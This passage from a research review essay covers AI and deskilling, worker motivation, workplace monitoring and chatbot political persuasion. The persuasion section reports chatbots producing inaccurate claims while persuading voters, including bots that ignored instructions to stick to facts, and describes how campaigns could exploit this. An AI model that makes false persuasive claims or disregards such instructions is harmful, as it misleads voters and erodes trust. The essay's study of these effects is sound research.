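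When the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it earlier did no better than the rest. They also did no worse, so the trial isn't evidence of deskilling. Hardly anyone would learn data science in three hours by any method. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on. They also found that its users had become worse at guessing which problems it could solve. The trial's main weakness is that many people seem to have dropped out. There were 573 consultants according to the abstract, but 986 participants and 487 who handed in work according to the text.

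Other trials agree that people often learn less when AI gives them answers, but not always. Fan describes several:

- Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.
- Liu, Christian and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 people, who did worse (and gave up sooner) on their own after brief help from AI. The harm was mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.
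- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their scores on a later test without it, and most of the gain was still there a week later. People who had asked it to explain things gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

How people use AI seems to explain much of the difference. Programmers in the Anthropic trial who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or fix their code did far worse. But the researchers didn't assign people to ask for explanations, and more curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more, with or without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People in that study solved logic puzzles, and those who asked an AI for help did worse when they could no longer ask, but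 people who are bad at puzzles probably ask for more help. People also asked more often when the experimenters made asking cheaper, which self-selection doesn't explain, and AI help is now cheap or free for most people.

Bastani and colleagues' trial is the best evidence that design matters, because it randomly assigned each student a tool. Withholding answers isn't always enough, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those who got only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than those who were told what to change. Combining the two worked best. Beginners may not know enough to use a question such as "What could you improve?"

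### Skills that lasted

Customer service workers seem to have kept some of what they learned from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. As Tsipursky reports, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. Less experienced agents had also started to communicate more like the company's best agents.

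Outages are a useful test because nobody could choose them, but they were presumably much shorter than the years over which the accountants forgot their routine work. The study also covered only one company. Still, it weakens the idea that using AI always makes people dependent on it. Agents may learn from the AI because they see a good reply, decide whether to use it, and then find out how the customer reacts. A student who copies an answer to a math problem learns much less.

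The evidence on lawyers is more mixed. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) describes a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. AI improved the quality of the lawyers' work by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average lawyer ahead of roughly 63% of colleagues. When the lawyers later worked without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it were 0.45 standard deviations ahead of those who hadn't.

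Junior lawyers showed no average gain. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that more of them did either well or badly than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Some people's training can therefore suffer badly even when the average gain is near zero. The senior lawyers presumably already knew enough to judge the AI's drafts and pick up good ideas from them.

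Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers in another trial, says in the interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that law students who used AI to pull together legal materials did better later, even without AI. The researchers had expected these students to struggle to apply the rules without it. A good summary may have given them a clearer idea of the rules, as a good textbook would. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than many real assignments.

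Chess players have been able to practice against strong computers for decades. Research that Yao cites found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer took the place of the opponent, so the player still had to think about every move. Players also can't use computers in competitions, so they have a reason to learn.

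Three randomized trials of AI tutors from 2026 also produced different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reported that math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations after eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor. That was more than a year of typical progress, and stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so it isn't surprising that the gains were small and similar to those from the lessons alone. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), by a different Liu and colleagues, found that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the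 36th percentile.

The trials differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered. In Sierra Leone, teachers decided when students used the tutor, and students may have had fewer other sources of help. Google was also testing its own product. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI tutors generally improve learning or that they generally damage it.

### Losing a skill and never gaining one

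The studies of the Polish doctors and the Anthropic programmers are about different problems, though people often cite them as evidence of the same one. The doctors had been good at finding growths for decades, so any loss of skill was deskilling. The programmers had never known the library and learned less than they would have without AI, which is a small-scale version of never-skilling.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it describes. A hospital could check for deskilling by turning its AI off one day a week and comparing doctors' detection rates on those days with their rates before they used AI. This wouldn't work for doctors who trained with AI from the start, because they have no earlier rate.

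Training can disappear without anyone intending it, as happened earlier when surgeons began to operate with robots. Surgeons had previously needed trainees to do part of the operation. With a robot, an expert at a console could do most of the procedure, so the trainees' help became optional and they had less to do. Yao cites research by Beane which found that the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and that some trainees found unofficial ways to practice.

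Yao looked for something similar among programmers. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he relied on likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those who showed these signs more strongly after ChatGPT's release had rating gains about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, there was no clear difference.

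Skill still rose, but 6% more slowly, and the pattern is only indirect evidence of AI use. The change in how people practiced also didn't coincide closely with the release of ChatGPT or of the earlier coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The elite users may have been more motivated or may have used AI to check their understanding. Yao thinks a test without AI is useful because it distinguishes people who learn with AI from people who use it instead of practicing.

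Fan describes an analysis of the largest dataset, 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. Something else may also have changed in those years, but most other causes of weaker learning would have lowered both sets of scores, so the combination is hard to explain without AI.

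*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that recent trials don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss. Students who learn less in one term may catch up in the next, especially if they fail an exam and change their habits. Or they may fall further behind, because later lessons build on earlier ones. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to learn what happens over a whole career, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

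Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mostly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, while firms are hiring fewer of the juniors who would have replaced them. If that is right, firms could do well for twenty years and then run short of people who can supervise the AI. But this assumes that AI will still need their supervision by then. That assumption was safe in 2021, but it is much less safe in late 2026, now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

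### The calculator objection

Many people respond to these worries by pointing to calculators. Most adults can no longer do long division quickly, but it hardly matters because they have phones. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. Teachers had once feared that calculators would ruin children's math.

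The objection is a good one, because a test without AI measures performance in conditions that may be rare at work. In colonoscopy, for example, the benefit of AI could outweigh the loss of skill. In a review of 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found growths in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. If the whole Polish decline of 6 points was due to deskilling, detection would still improve overall as long as the tool was available for more than about 43% of examinations. At 90% availability, the average gain would be about 6.6 points.

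That calculation may be too generous to AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. If the true gain were only 2 points, the tool would have to be available 75% of the time to make up for the lost skill. If the tool didn't help, losing skill by using it would be a net loss even if it never broke down. A three-month test at Zhou's own hospital found no significant benefit, and her unit stopped using the tool.

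Calculators also differ from AI because they almost always give the right answer and leave the person to decide what to calculate. Someone who understands a mortgage can use a calculator for the multiplication, but asking a chatbot whether to take the mortgage hands over the decision that requires understanding. This difference shows up in math, where calculators had raised exam scores but a plain chatbot lowered them in Bastani's trial.

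A skill is also still useful if the tool makes mistakes that its user could catch. In a trial Tsipursky describes with 758 knowledge workers, people with AI did better on 18 ordinary consulting tasks. On one task that the researchers chose because the AI couldn't handle it, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. Newer models would probably do better on that task, but users can't always tell when a new model has reached its limits. Expertise doesn't always prevent these errors. In research Yao cites, experienced radiologists as well as novices made more wrong diagnoses with wrong advice from AI than with no advice.

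As AI gets better, there is less reason in most jobs to keep a skill in case the AI fails. If an AI makes one serious mistake in 10,000 cases and a skilled person working alone makes 50, few employers will pay people to stay in practice, and they would probably miss many of the AI's mistakes anyway. Flying is different because a rare failure can kill hundreds of people, so it is worth paying for regular training that pilots will almost never need.

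Some skills matter because people need them to learn others, even if they never use them again. A student who never learns to simplify an equation will have trouble with physics, even if she has software that does it for her. Loan officers in Acemoglu's model have the same problem with reading files. A calculator can replace a skill that few others depend on without much harm, but chatbots can do the beginner's exercises in almost any subject. The best response to the calculator objection therefore concerns children and trainees more than experienced workers.

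Beginners also complicate Belshaw's test of who gets to decide. A trainee who lets AI write her reports can't make an informed choice to give up the skill, because she doesn't yet know what it would be worth to her. Her employer may know, but has little reason to tell her if it expects her to leave in two years.

Finally, the objection depends on the tool staying cheap. Nobody can raise the price of a calculator after selling it, but companies mostly charge for AI by the month or by use. Suppose it would cost an accounting firm $6,000 per employee to retrain staff who have forgotten how to work without AI. If only one company sold suitable AI, it could raise its price by a total of nearly $6,000 per employee before the firm would be better off going back to working without it. Economists would call the increase rent, and the loss of skill would have made it possible. With several sellers,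 the firm could switch to another AI without its staff relearning the old skills, so the loss would give no seller much power over the firm.

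## Whether AI lowers motivation at work

A person can keep a skill and stop wanting to use it. AI might cause this by taking over the interesting part of a job, by making a person's effort feel pointless compared with what a machine can do, or by letting an employer watch its staff closely instead of trusting them. These causes have different remedies. A copywriter who is bored because ChatGPT writes all her first drafts could go back to writing some of them herself, but that wouldn't help a call center worker whose software times her breaks.

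### Losing the interesting part of a task

Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how working with AI on one task affects how people feel about the next. In four experiments, 3,562 people did office tasks such as drafting an email, writing a Facebook post or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both on their own (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

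ChatGPT improved the work. The performance reviews, for example, were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when its users moved on to a task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20% on average, according to the researchers' summary in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. People who worked without AI throughout felt much the same from one task to the next.

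The participants also felt less in control while using ChatGPT and regained that feeling when they worked alone. This fits poorly with one of the researchers' explanations. They call a sense of control a key part of intrinsic motivation, but motivation fell as control rose. They also suggest that AI does the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones. That could make the first task dull, but the second task still had all its interesting parts. It seems more likely that people were comparing the two tasks, since writing an email from scratch feels slow just after a chatbot has produced one in seconds.

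If contrast is the cause, the effect should be worst for people who keep switching between working with AI and working without it, and someone who used AI for almost everything might hardly notice it. The experiments can't settle this, or show whether people who use AI every day come to like their jobs less, because participants rated their feelings after only a task or two. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* followed employees over time and linked AI use to later burnout through lower intrinsic motivation. The researchers accounted for earlier levels of both, but they measured people only twice and didn't assign anyone to use AI, so something else could explain the link. For example, some employers may have brought in AI because their staff already had too much to do.

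There is better evidence that people enjoy their work less when AI takes the lead. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of sharing a 1,000-word creative writing task with AI. In one, the AI came up with the ideas, then outlined, drafted and edited the piece, while the person mostly accepted or rejected the results. People who worked this way were less satisfied, the writing was worse, and the task took about as long as it did in the other two arrangements.

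Professional illustrators had a more practical reason to do less when they used AI. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* that with AI, quality improved faster at first but further effort then added much less. According to the HKU Bulletin (2026), many of the illustrators who used AI stopped after 60 minutes, while those without it worked until the deadline and kept improving their pictures.

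Chen and colleagues describe this as weaker motivation, but the illustrators may have cared about their work as much as ever. They could see that more time would make little difference, and the HKU Bulletin calls their choice a rational trade-off. Either way, the client gets a picture that is good enough but could have been better. A fifth of the illustrators who had access to AI didn't use it, perhaps because they preferred to draw.

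### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured persistence by giving people a "skip" button. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so anyone could give up on a problem without losing any pay.

In the first experiment, one group did 12 fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant at the side of the screen. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and the participants did three more problems alone. They solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

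Those gaps are probably too large. Liu and colleagues tried to remove people who couldn't do fractions by excluding anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but such people in the AI group could still pass by asking the AI. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members.

The second experiment was larger and avoided this problem by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with people who had lost the AI solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%. Those who had lost the AI skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People who had lost the AI solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the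 others solved 89% and skipped 1%. The loss of persistence was therefore clear in two experiments, but one of those had the faulty exclusion rule and the other was the smallest of the three.

The average for the second experiment conceals large differences between people who used the AI in different ways:

| Use of the AI | People | Problems solved without it | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
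| Mostly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None, though they had access | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, no access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Nearly all the harm was among people who asked for answers, but Liu and colleagues say that this part of their evidence is not necessarily causal. The groups had done about equally well on the easy fractions. Yet the people who ignored the AI later solved 89% of the problems, while the comparison group, which had the same practice, solved 77%. Unless that was luck, the people who ignored the AI were better at fractions or more determined to begin with, and the easy test didn't show it. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested from the start.

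Skipping is also an imperfect measure of persistence. Liu and colleagues treat it as independent of ability because there was no penalty for guessing, but people who have just worked through a dozen fraction problems without help are in better practice and have less reason to give up on the next one. Some of the extra skipping may therefore reflect less practice rather than less willingness to try.

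The sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after the AI was taken away. These results don't show whether the effect lasts until the next morning, or grows or fades with daily use. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and the AI becomes more tempting next time. If they are right, the effect would build up over months. But people might also get used to switching between working with and without AI, as drivers do with automatic and manual cars.

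The participants also earned the same few dollars whether they tried or not. An accountant who gives up on a set of figures has to explain this to her manager, and she may take some pride in getting them right. The experiments are fairly good evidence that a little AI help can make people quit sooner when nothing depends on their continuing. That condition applies to a good deal of learning but not to most jobs.

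### Effort beside a better machine

In 2026 mathematicians had to wonder whether AI would soon do the most valued part of their work better than they could, a question few experts faced in 2021. AI disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May, and more results followed over the summer. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, then surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the past couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that in the same survey 77% said AI had made them less motivated to work on research, while 10% said it had made them more motivated.

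Some written answers describe the feeling that effort has become pointless. One mathematician spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, then saw AI immediately find a much shorter proof, and decided to stop doing such proofs. Another found it hard to go to seminars when no individual's work seemed likely to matter in the future.

Other respondents were still interested but had become cautious. One had been put off at least two projects by the thought of spending two months on a published conjecture only for AI to solve it in one attempt. That concern is closer to the illustrators' reasoning than to boredom. A 50% chance that AI will solve the problem first halves the expected value of two months' work for a student who needs publications, however much she enjoys the problem.

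Worry about jobs also makes the results harder to interpret. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get a position that could lead to tenure. The survey results don't distinguish students who have lost interest in mathematics from those who love it but expect nobody to pay them for it. Romero reports that 55% of those who used AI for research disliked doing so, and 31% liked it. Of the 181 who answered a question about how they paid for a subscription, 62% were paying at least partly with their own money. One respondent would rather never use AI for mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with people who did.

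The sample wasn't random because the survey spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that it isn't rigorous data collection and that their own opinions may have influenced the questions. They collected the answers in September and early October, during a run of startling results but before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Motivation may have fallen further since the survey, or it may recover as the shock wears off. One respondent thought that many mathematicians were grieving and would feel better in time.

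Some senior mathematicians are more hopeful. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that the profession should care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding, judgment and communication. They want departments to consider talks, discussion and oral exams as well as papers when hiring.

The survey gives their proposal only partial support. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), young mathematicians most often gave deep understanding and beauty as their reasons for doing mathematics, with solving problems third. But more than half would not want to stay if their main creative work became explaining proofs that machines had found. One compared reading an AI's proof to crossing a bridge between two mountains without touching the rock in the valley below. People who feel this way want the understanding that comes from finding the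 proof themselves. Others care less about how they come to understand. One wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

Mathematicians may be unusually vulnerable to this kind of discouragement because a theorem needs proving only once. If AI proves it first, a student who then finishes her own proof has much less to publish. By contrast, a nurse's patients still need her even if a machine in another hospital is better at the job. Chess players have kept competing for decades after computers overtook them, because their aim is to beat other people. Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal would make mathematics a little more like chess by rewarding what a person understands and can explain.

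We have little evidence on whether people in other occupations feel the same way. *Validating the AIM–N* presents a questionnaire that covers students' belief that AI makes their effort redundant. The paper recommends following students from their first year to their last to find out whether the belief spreads as AI improves or fades as students come to treat AI like a calculator. Researchers could usefully do the same with newly hired programmers or translators.

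### Monitoring in place of trust

An employer that can't see everything its staff do has to make the job worth keeping. Acemoglu has a simple model of this in *Harms of AI*. Let e be the burden of working hard, measured in money, and q the chance that the employer catches a worker who shirks. If she works, she gets her pay minus e. If she shirks, she avoids the effort but loses her pay with probability q, so on average she gets (1 − q) times her pay. She will work only if her pay is at least e/q.

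Suppose e is 10 and q is 0.5. The employer must pay the worker 20, of which 10 compensates her for her effort and 10 is rent. The employer then installs software that raises q to 0.8, so pay can fall to 12.5. If the software costs 5, the worker loses 7.5 and the firm gains 2.5. Together they are 5 worse off, because the firm has spent 5 on monitoring and she does the same work as before.

AI makes this kind of monitoring cheaper. If the software cost only 1, the firm would gain 6.5 and have a much stronger reason to buy it. The worker would still lose 7.5, so society would lose only 1. Cheaper monitoring therefore wastes less each time a firm adopts it, but more firms will adopt it.

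Monitoring can also do some good, which the example leaves out by assuming the job would exist anyway. Suppose the worker produces only 15. No firm would pay her 20, but a firm with the cheaper software could hire her for a total of 13.5, and she would gain 2.5 by accepting. Monitoring may get some people jobs they otherwise wouldn't have, such as remote work that an employer wouldn't offer without a way to check on it.

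More seriously, the model assumes that e stays the same however closely the employer watches. A worker who likes her job and trusts her employer presumably finds it easier to make an effort. If monitoring makes her like the job less, e rises. With the software that costs 5, an increase in e from 10 to 12 would cancel the firm's gain, because the firm would have to pay her 15 and spend another 5 on the software. If e rose any further, both she and the firm would be worse off than before.

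Ford's assembly line is a historical example of e rising. The line made slow workers easy to spot, so the model with a fixed e would predict lower pay. But workers hated the job. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1987) reports that annual turnover reached 370% in 1913, so Ford had to hire nearly four people a year for every job. In January 1914 the company roughly doubled pay, to $5 a day. In the model, pay rises from 20 to 25 if q goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and e doubles. Ford's workers could quit and find other work, so the company had a reason to pay for the unpleasantness of the line.

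*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested this more directly at a call center where the employer varied how closely it monitored staff. Some employees cheated more when they were less likely to get caught, as Acemoglu's model assumes. But a substantial proportion behaved the same either way, and the difference was related to how well people thought the employer treated them. An employer could therefore lose more than it gains if close monitoring offends the people who were honest anyway.

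AI extends monitoring to work that was once hard to monitor. An assembly line controls a worker's pace but reveals little about her judgment. A call center supervisor might listen to five of an agent's 250 calls in a week, whereas software can now transcribe and score all of them. It can also score emails, reports and computer code. As q approaches 1, pay in the model falls toward e and the rent disappears, so lawyers and engineers could start to face pressures once typical of factory work. But a low score doesn't prove shirking, because software may mark an agent down for a long call that she spent solving a difficult problem.

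Algorithmic management, meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, is already common. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) surveyed managers in six countries and found that 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 40% in Japan. Many of these tools are fairly simple, so the figures don't measure how many firms use AI to monitor workers.

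It is doubtful that monitoring makes workers more productive. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined studies of electronic monitoring and found no sign that it improved performance on average, while monitored workers had slightly higher stress. Acemoglu told the Senate that AI tools were often used for intensive monitoring that harmed workers and added little to productivity. This fits his model, in which monitoring lets a firm pay less without producing more. But most of the studies Ravid and colleagues combined are older than ChatGPT, and they measure stress and performance, so they don't test the model's main prediction that closer monitoring lowers pay.

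### When AI makes work more engaging

Some workers are more motivated with AI. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* reports a moderate link between working with AI and being engaged in one's job, which it traces to people finding their work more meaningful and having more confidence in their creative ability. *Perceived Generative AI Complementarity in Relation to Job Engagement and Job Embeddedness* suggests that AI may increase engagement by giving people immediate feedback and taking over repetitive processing, which can leave them more time for interpretation and judgment. Deciding how to use AI can also be interesting in itself.

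These findings and Wu's could both be right, although they appear to contradict each other. Wu and colleagues measured how people felt when they had to work without AI after using it, while the studies of engagement concern people who still have it. The evidence for engagement is weaker in one respect, because people who already enjoy their jobs may be more willing to experiment with AI and to think well of it.

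Several of the young mathematicians also liked what AI did for their work. One got stuck much less often because AI always had another suggestion. Another could write code dozens or hundreds of times more efficiently but found the loss of control depressing, and felt both motivated and demotivated. A third was getting more done than ever but had become much more pessimistic, because he or she expected AI to overtake the rest of the job within a year or so. When people answer a survey about whether they feel more or less motivated, their answers mix enjoyment of the tool with fear of what it will be able to do next.

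Longer studies of students have found gains too. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* reports that Iranian students of English who had lessons with help from ChatGPT became more motivated and more accurate writers than a comparison group. In an eight-week program, Chinese university students who used Duolingo and similar AI tools became more motivated because they felt more in control and less anxious. These studies lasted for weeks, which is an advantage over the experiments by Wu and Liu. But a language app makes learners do the exercises, whereas employees often use AI to do the task for them.

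*Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of the research, concludes that AI's effect on motivation depends on whether workers experience it as a helper, a possible replacement or a form of surveillance. It adds that workers who can decide how to use AI may reorganize their jobs around the parts they find meaningful. But even a helpful tool can make work more stressful if the employer responds by expecting more output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied software that suggests replies to customer service agents. If an employer used similar software to grade the agents' replies instead, the agents would probably feel very differently about it.

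## How far AI can persuade voters

Critics also expect AI to make people easier to steer, and we have far more evidence on this than when Acemoglu wrote *Harms of AI* in 2021. Researchers have since run experiments on political persuasion with more than 100,000 people, many of whom spent about ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. The experiments give some idea of how the chatbots changed people's minds, which helps in judging whether the chatbots manipulated them.

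### Political advertising before chatbots

Campaigns have long paid to persuade voters, with modest results. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential election in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. They randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked what they thought of the candidates. On average, the campaign ads moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the change in voting intentions could be due to chance.

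Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid larger ones, as it could if an ad won over some viewers and put off others. Attack ads and positive ads had similarly small effects, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to them in much the same way.

Ads may do even less in real campaigns, where people can look away. Kalla and Broockman reviewed field experiments and concluded that persuasion early in a general election campaign wears off before election day and that persuasion close to election day reliably fails (quoted in Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022). Still, a very small effect can decide a close race, since a candidate who would otherwise get 49.8% of the vote needs only a fraction of a point more to win.

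Microtargeting, which means tailoring a message to a person or a small group, can only help if people respond differently to the same message. The experiments with presidential ads suggest that they mostly don't, although many people expect microtargeting to work better than a generic message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) describes the assumption that responses differ as disputed but adds that most scholars think microtargeting works. When Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had a language model tailor its messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, the tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

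Social media feeds work differently because the platform decides which messages people see. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that exposure to digital content varies far more than its power to persuade. A platform could therefore probably help a cause more by showing an ordinary message to ten times as many people than by improving its wording. This doesn't show that feeds have changed many votes, since ten times a tiny effect may still be small.

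### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of persuasion by chatbots is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

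GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained.

The researchers then tested what made the models more persuasive. One method used a "reward model", a second AI that predicts how much a reply will change a person's mind. They trained a version of GPT-4o to do this using 56,283 earlier conversations. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

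| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Rose, if training was otherwise the same |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 | Fell by 13 points |
| A reward model to choose replies (open models) | 2.3 | Fell by 2 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Fell from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o |

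Personalization added only 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. The researchers told the models what each person thought and why, and trained them on details such as age, gender and party. The result weakens the part of Zuboff's case that treats data about individuals as the main source of firms' power to influence them. But the comparison may understate the value of tailoring, because even a chatbot without this information can respond to what a person tells it during the conversation.

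The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two methods that political scientists have recommended for human campaigners, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out personal experiences, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

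The models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. About 81% of claims across the study were accurate. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven would be inaccurate.

The errors don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. If he is right, true claims help a campaign as much as false ones do, but a campaign can make more claims if it doesn't check them.

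Telling a model to use facts also doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four models in August 2025 and found no overall gain in persuasiveness. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

Most of this is ordinary persuasion, since people knew they were talking to an AI and it gave them reasons. But people are poor at noticing when the reasons are false. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. A campaign that knew this and let its chatbot make many unchecked claims would be manipulating voters by exploiting a weakness they don't see. Rand points out that accurate claims can also mislead if the chatbot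 leaves out the facts on the other side.

### Candidates and elections

People may hold firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about most policies. Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this harder case in a *Nature* study that Waldron describes. Their chatbots argued for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections.

About two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of ads in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. A person who goes from 20 to 24 on that scale sees Harris slightly more favorably but will almost certainly still vote for Trump. Rand himself told Scientific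 American that this was "not a huge effect".

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points, which Rand called shockingly large. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, which may explain part of the difference. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that effects also reached double digits in a related Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, a subject most people had presumably thought about less.

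Facts mattered here too. The bots were more persuasive when discussing policies than personalities, and far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai add that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

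Comparing AI with ads across separate studies is risky because the participants and questions differ. Early direct comparisons showed no advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 people and found that AI and human persuaders were about equally persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with real campaign videos and found a similar result.

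Earlier models had tied with humans, but newer ones did better. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a human advocate's video. For arguments against a higher minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for a campaign ad. The second comparison is weaker because the ad failed to play, so the researchers used an adjusted result from their earlier study instead. The videos also lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so part of the chatbots' advantage may be that they had longer to make their case.

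### AI against expert persuaders

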